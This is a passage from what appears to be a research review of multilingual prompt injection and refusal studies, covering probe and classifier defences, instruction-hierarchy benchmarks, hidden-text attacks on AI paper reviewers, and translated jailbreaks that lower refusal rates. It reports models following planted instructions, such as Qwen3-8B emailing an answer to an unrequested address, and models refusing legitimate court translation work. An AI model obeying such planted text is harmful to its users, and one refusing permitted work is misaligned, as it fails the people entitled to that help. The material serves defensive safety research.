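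The defence built on this result inserts a warning at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe gives a probability above 0.5. The warning is a few sentences stating that the model has just seen untrusted content, must not carry out any task from it, and will return to the user's request. The intervention stays active for the next three turns. The table shows results on eight of the hardest attack settings and on normal tasks without attacks.

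| | Attacks that succeed, no defence (%) | With probe-triggered warning (%) | Normal tasks completed, no defence (%) | With constant warning (%) | With probe-triggered warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 2.9 | 65.6 | 54.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 | 3.2 | 50.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 | 3.0 | 93.8 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 82.4 | 89.7 |
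| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 | 7.0 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 |

A constant warning stopped attacks about as well as one triggered by the probe, so the protection comes from the warning itself. The probe keeps the warning out of most harmless tasks, where it makes the model less useful. A simpler measure, a safety reminder after every tool result, was nearly as good for some models. It cut the share of successful attacks to 0.1% on Qwen3.5-27B, but 18.2% still succeeded on Qwen3-8B.

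In this defence, a separate probe reads the model's signal and triggers a written warning. This doesn't make the model use the signal itself, and the model can still ignore the warning. In one failure, a user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. Qwen3-8B picked a suitable restaurant but, despite the inserted warning, then emailed its answer to an address the user had never mentioned.

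Dong and colleagues tested this defence only in English. On the Hindi web page, it would need a cut-off that suits Hindi. The paper gives only AUROCs for Chinese, so its results don't show whether the English cut-off works there. The warning is also in English, and nobody has checked whether it works as well in a Hindi conversation.

### Classifiers that read only the text

A developer can run a separate classifier on the text before the assistant reads it, instead of relying on the assistant's internal states. This works with closed models, and the developer can train the classifier directly on the languages that matter.

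In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested a prompt injection detector in English and Bangla. The detector combined a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with a simpler classifier based on sequences of one to three characters. They generated 1.43 million examples by machine-translating attack templates and ordinary texts and inserting the attacks into the texts. They used different categories of attack for training and testing. The combined classifier reached an F1 of 0.92 and an AUROC of 0.93. Its F1 differed by 0.05 between the two languages, compared with 0.07 for the fine-tuned model alone.

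Attacks made up most of the test set, which inflates the F1. An English-only classifier in the same comparison flagged every text and still scored 0.83. It also showed almost no difference between the languages, so a small gap doesn't prove that a detector works well in both. The combined classifier's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 11% of clean texts, which would mean many false alarms for an assistant that mostly reads harmless pages.

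Muhtadi and Tazwar added a bilingual security notice to the assistant's system prompt when the classifier flagged a text. Averaged over seven models, the notice lowered the share of successful attacks by 10 percentage points in English and 6 in Bangla. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reductions were 30 and 12 points. Muhtadi and Tazwar suspect that some Bangla attacks escape detection, but the notice may also have less effect when the surrounding text is in Bangla.

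Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, trained no classifier at all. They converted 13,811 English attack prompts into vectors with a multilingual embedding model, which is meant to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings in any language. The score of a new prompt x is its highest cosine similarity to any entry c on the English list:

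s(x) = max over c of cos(f(x), f(c)),

where f is the embedding model. A prompt that scores above a cut-off is blocked before it reaches the assistant. They tested this on machine-translated Russian, Chinese and Arabic prompts typed directly to a model, not on instructions planted in tool results.

On a dataset of mostly formulaic attacks, the AUROC was 0.99 in English and 0.85 to 0.88 in translation. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method caught 92% of attacks in English and 79 to 88% in the other languages. On a more varied dataset of unsafe prompts, the AUROC was about 0.6 in every language, including English, and the method caught only 3 to 6% of unsafe prompts. The main problem on this dataset was the variety of the prompts rather than translation, since many of them didn't resemble anything on the list.

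Like a text classifier, an internal probe can be used on another model's conversations. Dong and colleagues fed runs from the other models into Qwen3-8B and applied its probe to the resulting states. This probe detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. A developer could therefore monitor an assistant, even a closed model, with a small model chosen because it handles Hindi well. However, Dong and colleagues tested this only on English runs.

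## Which instruction wins when two languages conflict: behavioural tests of injection

An assistant without a separate detector depends on how the model handles conflicting instructions. To measure this, researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, vary the language of each, and count how often the model follows the one with more authority. These tests reveal little about the model's internal states, but they also work on closed models.

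Most multilingual tests of instruction following contain no such conflict. Multilingual benchmarks such as Multi-IF, M-IFEval, Marco-Bench-MIF and XIFBench followed IFEval, a 2023 set of English instructions chosen so that a program can check whether a model followed them. Models' scores on these benchmarks vary substantially between languages. But as Moon and colleagues point out, the benchmarks mainly test whether a model follows an instruction, not whether it ignores one it should ignore. A high score in Hindi shows that a model can follow Hindi instructions from the company that runs the assistant, but this ability becomes a risk if the model also follows Hindi instructions from a web page.

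### How XIH-Bench works

Moon and colleagues built a benchmark, XIH-Bench, that tests both abilities together. The conflict is between system and user, system and tool, or user and tool. Each of the two instructions can be in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese, which gives 36 ordered pairs of languages. The 78,894 cases cover four kinds of conflict:

- Format: the higher-ranking instruction might require JSON and the lower-ranking one XML.
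- Task: the higher one asks for a translation of a passage into Korean, and the lower one asks a question about the passage.
- Access control: the model may reply "Access Granted" only if it receives the right code, and the lower instruction tries to get that reply without it.
- Persona: each instruction assigns a different identity, and the model has to introduce itself.

The researchers run each task with and without the conflicting instruction and compute the hierarchy compliance rate:

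HCR = score with the conflicting instruction / score without it.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97.2% with an English system prompt and no conflict, averaged over the four kinds of task. When a French user message contradicted the system prompt, the score fell to 48.4%, so the HCR is 48.4/97.2, or 49.8%. With a French system prompt and a conflicting English user message, the score fell from 95.9% to 21.0%, an HCR of 21.9%. The model did the tasks almost perfectly in both languages when there was no conflict, so the gap isn't due to poor French.

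The 13 models, all from 2024 and 2025, are three versions of GPT-5, two of Claude 4.5, three Llama models, two Qwen3 models and three Mistral models. Averaged over all models and languages, the HCR was 45% when a user contradicted the system prompt, 56% when a tool result did, and 61% when a tool result contradicted the user. The models therefore lost almost half of their score on average when instructions conflicted.

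Scores depended far more on the model than on the language. GPT-5 averaged about 97% and Qwen3-30B averaged 21%. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 36%, and the three Llama models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, all scored around 50%.

GPT-5's HCR was 89% even in its worst combination, a Chinese system prompt against a Spanish user message. But the conflicts in XIH-Bench are fairly simple, and attackers can search for wording that works. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) optimised planted text to make assistants store false memories about their users, and succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts on the later GPT-5.5.

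### Instructions that are hard to displace and hard to ignore

A language can affect the result in two ways. It can make the higher-ranking instruction more or less effective, and it can make the lower-ranking one harder or easier to override. The table averages the published results over all 13 models and the three pairs of sources:

| HCR (%) | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | French | Hindi |
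|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the higher-ranking instruction | 56.7 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Language of the lower-ranking instruction | 51.9 | 55.1 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 56.0 |

English instructions are the most effective when the model should follow them and the hardest to override when it shouldn't. Hindi instructions are the least effective in the first case and the easiest to override in the second. Moon and colleagues conclude that the stronger a model is in a language, the more weight it gives to every instruction in that language, including those from a source with no authority.

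The results favour the company with English instructions and a Hindi web page. When the system prompt was in English and the contradictory tool result was in Hindi, the HCR was 65.6%, the highest of the 36 language combinations for those two sources. It was 55.1% when both were in English, and 51.1%, the lowest of the 36, when the system prompt was in Hindi and the tool result was in English.

The access-control task, which most resembles an attack, did not follow this pattern. Six representative models followed rules best when they were written in Hindi, with an HCR of 54.0%, compared with 50.2% for English. Chinese attacks were the hardest to resist, with an HCR of 45.2%, compared with 49–51% for the other five languages. Every version kept the phrase "Access Granted" in English, so even a Hindi attack contained some English, which may have reduced the differences between languages.

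The averages also hide differences between models:

| | Most effective higher-ranking language | Hardest lower-ranking language to override | Easiest lower-ranking language to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | English (91.9) | English (84.6) | German (90.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | English (71.0) | English (57.8) | German (62.8) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | English (55.5) | Chinese (42.8) | Hindi (54.4) |
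| Qwen3-30B | Chinese (25.2) | English (18.7) | Hindi (27.5) |
| Mistral-Small | German (40.6) | English (31.7) | Hindi (46.0) |
| Ministral-14B | Chinese (37.3) | Chinese (26.7) | Hindi (36.1) |
| Ministral-8B | Chinese (35.2) | Chinese (26.0) | Hindi (38.3) |

Moon and colleagues attribute these exceptions to specialisation. Qwen's developers present it as especially strong in Chinese, and Mistral advertises its command of European languages. Moon and colleagues say a language has "implicit authority" if its instructions are unusually effective when they have higher priority and unusually hard for lower-priority instructions to override. They find this for Chinese only in Qwen3-30B, and for German, Spanish and French together only in Mistral-Small.

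The evidence for the first half of this claim is good. Chinese instructions from a higher-ranking source had an HCR of 25.2% in Qwen3-30B, while every other language was at 21% or below. The second half holds only if Hindi is included. Chinese instructions from a lower-ranking source had an HCR 6% lower than the average of the other five languages, but Qwen3-30B overrides Hindi unusually easily. Without Hindi, Chinese is slightly easier to override than the average. The same is true of the three European languages in Mistral-Small.

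The smaller Mistral models are a bigger problem for the explanation. In both, Chinese was the most effective language from above and the hardest to override from below, although Mistral advertises European languages. Chinese was also the hardest to override in Llama-3.1-70B, though Meta doesn't officially support it. A model's favoured language may still matter, but a developer's list of supported languages doesn't reliably identify it.

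### The Language Boundary Effect

Models followed the hierarchy somewhat better when the two instructions were in different languages. Moon and colleagues call this the Language Boundary Effect. It appeared in 12 of the 13 models and averaged 3.0 percentage points.

For a given pair of languages, the effect is the average HCR of the two mixed combinations minus the average HCR of the two same-language ones. The figures for English and Hindi, averaged over all models and sources, are:

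| HCR (%) | English lower-ranking instruction | Hindi lower-ranking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| English higher-ranking instruction | 51.9 | 60.9 |
| Hindi higher-ranking instruction | 50.6 | 51.7 |

The mixed combinations average 55.8% and the same-language ones 51.8%, so the effect is 4.0 points, the largest among the 15 language pairs. The smallest is 2.2 points, for Chinese paired with either English or Hindi.

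The effect averages both directions, so it can be positive even when a language difference helps in only one. An English rule holds much better against a Hindi instruction than against an English one, but a Hindi rule holds no better against an English instruction than against a Hindi one, and in these figures slightly worse.

The effect also varies by source. It is 6.2 points when a tool result contradicts the user, but only 1.3 points when a tool result contradicts the system prompt and 1.6 points when the user contradicts the system prompt. After adjusting for model, source, task and languages, Moon and colleagues found an advantage of 4.1 points for format conflicts and 3.1 points for task conflicts, but none for persona conflicts. A separate, exploratory estimate for access control was 1.3 points. The adjusted effect was largest in the Mistral models (4.8 points) and not statistically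 significant in the GPT models, which had little room to improve.

Moon and colleagues suggest that writing the two instructions in different languages helps the model keep them apart. If a model processes English and Hindi partly separately, two English instructions would interfere with each other more than an English and a Hindi one. They compare this to an earlier method that labels each token with its source, such as system, user or data, and makes models better at following the instruction hierarchy. They call their explanation a hypothesis because they didn't examine or change any internal states.

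This explanation does not easily account for the lack of an effect for personas, because a general separation of sources should help the model keep to its assigned identity as much as to a required format. The difference between sources is also hard to explain. Moon and colleagues suggest that models with weaker compliance rely more on the language difference, but among the three pairs of sources, the effect was largest where compliance was highest.

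### What the conflicts suggest about shared features

Conflicting instructions interfere with each other almost as much when they are in different languages as when they are in the same one. Even when the languages differ, a conflict lowers the models' scores by about 45%, and the difference in language recovers only about 3 points. If a model converted every instruction to the same language-free form before resolving a conflict, the combination of languages should matter only through how well the model understood each one. If it handled each language entirely separately, a Hindi instruction might not interfere with an English one at all. The results are much closer to the first case, which fits the evidence that task vectors transfer between languages.

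Some information about language must still affect which instruction wins, but it need not be part of how the model represents instructions. A sentence in a different language or script stands out from the surrounding text, and the model may be more likely to treat it as quoted material. Testing Hindi written in Latin letters could show how much of the effect depends on script. A more direct test would change only the language component of the model's internal states at the planted instruction. If a Hindi instruction then interfered with an English rule as much as an English instruction does, that would support Moon and colleagues' explanation.

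### Translated attacks on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead tested whether attacks that work in English still work in translation. They used an automated search to find English attacks that would make Gemini 2.0, without added defences, send a user's passport number to an attacker. They then translated the attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74% of the attacks, especially the most successful ones. Some weaker attacks succeeded more often, most of all in Chinese.

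This doesn't show that Gemini resists attacks better in those four languages. The search selected English wordings because they worked, so the success of the best ones probably depended partly on details that translation destroys. Rewording them in English might have weakened them too. Attacks that were already weak could not get much weaker and had more room to improve. A fair comparison would run the search separately in each language. Shi and colleagues note that their test was not a systematic study.

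They also describe spotlighting, a defence whose effectiveness may depend on the language. It inserts a special token at regular intervals into untrusted text, every eight characters in their example, and tells the model not to treat the marked text as instructions. Their experiments suggested that it works mainly by breaking up the words of an attack. They expect it to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word, but they didn't test this.

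### Agents with users in 12 languages

Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, translated four benchmarks for AI agents from English into 11 languages. One of them, the Agent Security Benchmark, tests whether attackers can make an agent misuse its tools, for example through injected prompts or false entries in its memory. The researchers ran 400 of its tasks in each language. They translated the user's side of the task but kept the tools and documents in English. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in nine of the languages:

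| Attack success (%) | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, input first translated into English | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7 | – | 48.2 |
| Spanish | 39.2 | 35.7 | 57.6 |
| German | 40.0 | 38.7 | 65.0 |
| Hebrew | 40.5 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| Arabic | 42.5 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| Hindi | 55.0 | 48.0 | 63.3 |
| Japanese | 56.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 57.0 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 35.5 | 44.7 |

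GPT-5-mini was safest in English, but the amount of training text can't explain its other results. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and both have plenty of text online, yet attacks succeeded in 39% of Spanish cases and 57% of Portuguese ones. Attacks succeeded most often in Chinese, much more often than in Hebrew or Arabic. Agents also didn't consistently resist attacks best in the languages where they did ordinary tasks best.

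Qwen2-7B was safest in Chinese, which Hofman and colleagues attribute to its strong training in that language. The figures for this model are uncertain, though, because the paper lists attack success in English as 48.2% in one table and 53.4% in another. The higher figure would make English less safe than Arabic or Japanese.

Hofman and colleagues also translated each prompt back into English before giving it to the model, and the results cast doubt on the smaller differences between languages. GPT-5-mini became about as safe for Portuguese and Chinese as for the original English, but attack success for Hebrew rose from 40.5 to 48.0%. They take the remaining gap as a sign of deeper differences in how models represent languages. But the model received English in every case, so the gap more likely comes from changes in wording during translation. If those changes can raise attack success from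 33% for the original English to 48%, a seven-point difference between English and German is weak evidence of how the model treats German.

It is also unclear whether the attacks were translated. Hofman and colleagues write that they preserved the adversarial prompts exactly, but later describe the attacks as direct translations. If the attacks stayed in English, the test resembles the cases in XIH-Bench where an English tool result contradicts a user who writes in another language. GPT-5-mini was in both studies, and its results agree fairly well. It was safest in English and least safe in Hindi and Chinese in both, although five languages are too few to be conclusive. In XIH-Bench, its HCR with conflicting English tool results was 98% for English-speaking users, 95% for German, 91% for Spanish, 90% for Chinese and 85% for Hindi.

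Language seems to matter less when the user is the one trying to misuse an agent. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested illicit requests in seven languages and found that language had a limited effect.

### Hidden instructions in documents

In an early comparison of attack languages, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) gave translation systems questions, each with an added instruction to answer it instead of translating it. For Czech-to-Ukrainian and Japanese-to-Chinese systems, they tried the attack both in the source language and in English.

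The result depended on the type of system. When the simplest attack was in English, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 answered the question 23 percentage points less often, while language models fine-tuned for translation answered it 16 points more often and commercial online services 17 points more often. These systems are now out of date, but the test showed that English isn't always the best language for an attack.

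Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, hid instructions in 484 papers from ICML, a machine learning conference. They added white text at the bottom of the first page that told an automated reviewer to reject the paper and give it a low score. They wrote this in English and machine-translated it into Japanese, Chinese and Arabic. A Llama 3 model running on a laptop then reviewed each version:

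| Language of the hidden text | Average change in score (out of 10) | Harsher decision (% of papers) | Acceptance turned into strong rejection (% of papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.2 | 99.2 | 52.5 |
| Japanese | −5.2 | 99.0 | 42.4 |
| Chinese | −4.2 | 88.0 | 22.1 |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 19.8 | 0.0 |

Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic. This would match the results for Hindi in XIH-Bench, where instructions in a weaker language were easier to override. But errors in extracting text from the PDF files could also explain the Arabic result. Software often scrambles right-to-left text, and the researchers don't report checking that the Arabic sentence reached the model intact.

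They also had no control condition with a harmless Arabic sentence. The Arabic text changed the decision for 37% of papers but made it harsher for only 20%, so many of the changes may just reflect instability in the model's decisions. Official language support doesn't explain the pattern either, since Meta's list for the later Llama 3.1 models doesn't include Japanese, Chinese or Arabic.

*The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Tuong and colleagues, 2026) studies cross-language attacks on a similar target, models that judge how relevant search results are.

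### Does susceptibility follow training data or the favoured language?

The results do not fit a simple rise in susceptibility as training text becomes scarcer, which would have made attacks in Hindi and Arabic especially successful. Hindi instructions were the easiest to override in XIH-Bench, and the Arabic text hidden in papers had almost no effect. However, attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded much more often when the user's task was in Hindi than when it was in English.

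These results make sense if a model is more likely to follow instructions, legitimate or planted, in a language it handles well. An attack in a language the model handles poorly is then less likely to work, but the assistant is more vulnerable if the user or the company writes in that language. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how well the model handles the attacker's language compared with theirs, so a single susceptibility score for Hindi would be misleading.

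Training data and the favoured language each explain only part of the evidence. English usually has the most influence, and Chinese has more than expected in Qwen models. But neither explanation accounts for the gap between Spanish and Portuguese in MAPS, the influence of Chinese in the smaller Mistral models, or the strength of Hindi rules in the access-control task. Translation errors and the wording of particular attacks could account for some of these exceptions. None of the studies covers a language with as little training text as Yoruba or Amharic, where models most often fail to refuse harmful requests.

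The weakness of Hindi attacks may also be temporary. Shi and colleagues warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security. As models get better at Hindi, they may follow planted Hindi instructions more readily, unless developers also train them to respect the source of a Hindi instruction.

For now, the greater risk for Hindi speakers may come from English text planted on non-English pages, the most common mixture in Chen and colleagues' collection. Models followed the system prompt least well when it was in Hindi and the injected instruction was in English. A developer who only tests Hindi translations of known attacks against an English system prompt would be testing the combination in which models did best.

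## When the request, the source text and the answer are in different languages: effects on refusal

The request, the source text and the answer can each be in a different language, even when no instructions conflict. For example, someone may ask in English about a Hindi web page and want the answer in Swahili. Most multilingual safety tests translate the whole prompt. Models usually reply in the language of the prompt, so these tests change the language of the request and the answer together, along with that of any source text.

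If a model had a single refusal mechanism that worked identically in every language, it would refuse a harmful request equally often in English and Hindi. Translating the source text would not change the refusal rate, and asking for a Hindi answer would change only the language of the refusal. If the model instead represents harm more weakly in some languages, the language of the request should affect refusal most. If refusal fails at a late step, where the model turns a decision into text in a particular language, the language of the answer should affect refusal even when the request is in English.

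### The language of the request

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) varied the languages of the request, the source text and the answer separately. Each of their 296 tests combines a harmful request with the address of a web page that directly helps with it. The model has a tool for fetching pages, and an English system prompt tells it to consider first whether the request is appropriate and safe. The model can decline to fetch the page, fetch it and refuse to help, or fetch it and help.

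The experiments covered four open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 families, two larger ones (Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B), and four closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4). The languages were English, Chinese, Hindi and four that have little text online (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole).

When only the request was translated, the models fetched the page for 67.4% of harmful requests on average, compared with 46.9% in English. The closed models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. Their rate for harmless requests was about 95% in both languages, so they weren't using the tool more often for every foreign request.

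The evidence for Chinese and Hindi is much weaker. In the closed models, the rates were 43.9% for Chinese and 43.4% for Hindi, only slightly above English. When the researchers translated these requests back into English before the model read them, the rates were 45.6% and 42.1%, so changes in wording during translation could explain the whole difference. Translating the Igbo requests back lowered the rate from 73.3% to 50.0%, which suggests that most of the increase in Igbo comes from the language itself.

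Unfamiliar spelling had a similar effect. When the Hindi requests were in Latin letters, the rate at which the closed models fetched the page rose from 43.4% to 69.7%. For Chinese, it rose from 43.9% to 74.4%. The Hindi spelling followed a formal scheme that few people use in everyday typing, so ordinary romanised Hindi might have a smaller effect.

A request can also mix languages. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated either the phrase that asks for something ("write a script") or the harmful content ("exploit vulnerabilities") into Chinese or Spanish, and left the rest in English. In three of four comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek refused about 5 percentage points more often when the harmful content stayed in English, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The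 difference was 13.7 points for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish and close to zero for GPT-5.4-mini.

### The language of the page and of the answer

Translating only the web page made little difference. In Nawal and colleagues' comparison of the eight models with matching settings, the share of harmful answers fell by 0.9 percentage points in the small models and 3.1 in the closed ones. Most answers were still in English, so the test mostly changed only the language the models read.

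To vary the answer, the researchers kept the request in English and the page in another language, and added an instruction to respond only in English or only in the page's language. They compared cases in which the model fetched the page under both instructions. In the closed models, answering in Chinese or Hindi instead of English raised the share of harmful answers from 51.9% to 64.2%. For Igbo and Swahili, the share hardly changed (48.5% and 49.9%), but refusals did:

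| Refusals by the closed models (%) | Answer in English | Answer in the page's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese page | 35.6 | 27.8 |
| Hindi page | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| Igbo page | 31.3 | 38.6 |
| Swahili page | 30.6 | 48.3 |

The required answer language affects refusal even when the request and the page stay the same, which would be unexpected if the mechanism were fully shared across languages. A late step that works worse in low-resource languages doesn't explain the results either, because the models refused more often in the two languages with the least training text.

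The drop in refusals explains only part of the rise in harmful answers. Across the four languages, answering in the page's language instead of English produced a net increase of 103 harmful answers in 1,448 pairs. Fewer refusals accounted for 36 of these. Another 36 came from cases in which the model, when told to answer in English, had declined because of a language difficulty.

The effect also varies between models. Answering in Chinese raised Qwen-3.5-27B's share of harmful answers by 35.6 points. Answering in Swahili lowered GPT-4.1's share by 21.7 points, but for the other closed models, answering in Igbo or Swahili raised the share by 9.2 points. In the small models, answering in Igbo or Swahili lowered the share by 13.3 points, mainly because of Qwen-2.5-3B.

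Translating the request has a larger effect than changing the answer language alone. When the closed models had fetched the page in English, 45.2% of their English answers were harmful, compared with 73.5% of answers to Chinese requests and 69.9% of answers to Hindi requests. The models nearly always answered in the language of the request, so these increases of 25 to 28 points include any effect of the answer language. Changing only the answer language added about 12 points. The two comparisons use different cases, but they suggest that the request language contributes at least as much as the answer language.

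### When a harmless answer isn't a refusal

A drop in harmful answers, as in the small models, doesn't necessarily mean that a model refuses more. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini sort answers judged harmless into four groups. A refusal rejects the task or offers something safe instead. In a language deflection, the model declines because of the language, for example by saying that it can't read the page. A failed answer is garbled, too general to be useful, or about something else. The last group contains answers that the second judge considered at least partly harmful.

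Of 200 harmless answers that the small models gave when told to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% were refusals, while 51.5% were language deflections or failed answers. Some general answers may be deliberately vague, and counting none of them as failures lowers the second figure to 34.5%. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% were deflections or failures.

Refusals made up 77 to 91% of harmless answers in the closed models and 70 to 79% in the two larger open models combined. Those two open models differed sharply, with refusals making up more than 90% of harmless answers in every language for Qwen-3.5-27B but 17 to 46% for Gemma-4-31B. The second judge rated about half of Gemma's supposedly harmless answers as at least partly harmful. The Gemma figures come from only 17 to 22 answers per language, and no human checked how the answers were sorted.

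The same problem affects tests that translate the request. The table shows estimated outcomes after the model fetched the page. The small remainder was borderline.

| | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, English | 64.3 | 25.7 | 8.2 |
| Small models, four low-resource languages | 52.7 | 24.1 | 22.0 |
| Closed models, English | 46.5 | 47.9 | 3.2 |
| Closed models, Chinese and Hindi | 67.2 | 28.2 | 3.1 |
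| Closed models, four low-resource languages | 60.7 | 32.4 | 5.1 |

The small models gave harmful answers less often in the low-resource languages than in English, even though they also refused slightly less often. The difference arose because more of their answers failed. In a separate test, these models correctly summarised 99% of the English requests but only 10% of the Igbo ones. If a developer trained such a model on more Igbo text without further safety training, it could give harmful answers more often because it would be better able to answer.

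Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, raise the same concern about Indian languages. They wrapped harmful requests in persuasive arguments and gave them to Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English. The attacks succeeded in 68.3% of cases in Hindi and 23.2% in Punjabi. They warn that low rates in Punjabi may reflect shorter or less coherent answers rather than better safety.

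Other ways of measuring harm can lead to the same mistake. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) scored answers to adversarial prompts from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were not refusals averaged 73 in English and 51 in other languages. Part of the gap may come from a limit of 768 tokens per answer, which cut off more answers in scripts that need more tokens.

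Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful overstates how often attacks succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), attacks in low-resource languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by that count but 2.7% according to another scorer. Of 50 answers from Vicuna, an older open model, 31 only translated the harmful request back into English. Studies therefore need to report rates of refusal, harm and failure side by side.

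### Refusing legitimate work in a court

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, studied requests that a model should not refuse. They selected 100 severe passages from Swiss criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences, and asked models to translate or summarise them. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models for this kind of work. The passage, the instruction and the output could each be in German, French, Italian or English, which gave 5,200 prompts.

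Only two of the five models refused more than a handful of times. Their refusal rates for translation depended on the language they had to write:

| Refusals by output language (%) | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.9 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

Gemma-4-31B almost never refused, but it added warnings to 41.2% of its English translations and to 20 to 23% of those in the other languages. Qwen3-32B neither refused nor added warnings.

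Wuhrmann and colleagues describe the output language as the clearest influence on refusal, which is true of Llama but not of GPT-OSS. If only the output language mattered, Llama's refusal rate for German passages would be the average of its rates for French, Italian and English output. That average is 7.9%, and the observed rate was 8.8%. The predicted and observed rates were 4.0% and 5.4% for French passages, 7.0% and 4.6% for Italian, and 6.7% and 6.8% for English, so they match reasonably well except for Italian. For GPT-OSS, the same calculation predicts rates between 6.4% and 7.9%, but the observed rates range from 4.7% for French passages to 10.7% for English ones. The language of the passage, or of the instruction that goes with it, therefore matters at least as much in that model.

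The language of the instruction had a more consistent effect. Both models refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than in the output language. The odds of refusal (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing) were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. This would raise a 5% refusal rate to about 8% for Llama and 12% for GPT-OSS.

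Models may refuse less when the instruction and the passage are in different languages because the difference helps them treat the passage as material to work on. A difference in language also seemed to help models keep conflicting instructions apart. But in this test, whenever the instruction is in a different language from the passage, it is in the same language as the output, and that match could also explain why models refuse less.

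Wuhrmann and colleagues ran every prompt three times and found that chance accounted for about 27% of the variation in refusals and warnings. They also machine-translated most versions of the passages, so differences between source languages are less certain than the effect of the instruction.

Llama's high refusal rate in French may be specific to this model or task. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on harmless prompts that sound harmful, written entirely in French or German. The model refused about 17% of the prompts in each language, averaged over five topics.

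In one experiment, Wuhrmann and colleagues edited Llama's weights to remove its refusal directions, and refusals fell to zero across the benchmark, including in French. The same kind of internal signal therefore seems necessary for refusal whichever language the model writes in, though the language affects how often that signal leads to a refusal. The edit also weakened protection against real misuse, raising the rate of successful attacks on a standard test from 14.5% to 55.5%.

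### Agents that work entirely in one language

*Helpful to a Fault* tested tool-using agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, with a simulated user who pursued an illicit goal over several turns. It also adapted the tools to each language, so nearly everything in the conversation changed language together.

The study compares languages by their hazard ratio, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, divided by the same chance in English. The ratio was clearly above 1 for Gemini 3 Flash in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, and clearly below 1 for Qwen3-Next in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference from English in any of the languages. Languages with less training text did not consistently make the agents easier to misuse.

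Qwen3-Next's lower ratios seem to come from mistakes in using tools, since it often called the right tools but got results that didn't serve the user's goal. All three models completed harmless tasks about equally well in every language (Qwen3-Next scored 79.2 in English and 76.2 in Telugu), so such mistakes don't explain the results in general.

These results don't contradict those of Nawal and colleagues, who found the largest increase in page fetching in languages with far less text than Urdu or Telugu. The simulated user also presented the goal as innocent. If the models often failed to recognise the harm in English, there were fewer refusals for a change of language to prevent.

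### Does the output stage decide?

If refusal depends on a late, language-specific stage, changing only the language a model writes in should change its behaviour. Another experiment varied the output language separately from the prompt language.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, studied a decision instead of a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a country in a simulated conflict that it was already winning, with an instruction to reason in either English or Japanese:

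| Runs in which the model chose a nuclear strike (%) | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93 | 37 |
| Japanese prompt | 80 | 7 |

The language of the reasoning had a much larger effect than the language of the prompt. This suggests that the language a model reasons in can influence its decision, not just the wording of its answer. However, each condition had only 30 runs, and five of the nine models in the main experiment showed no effect of language.

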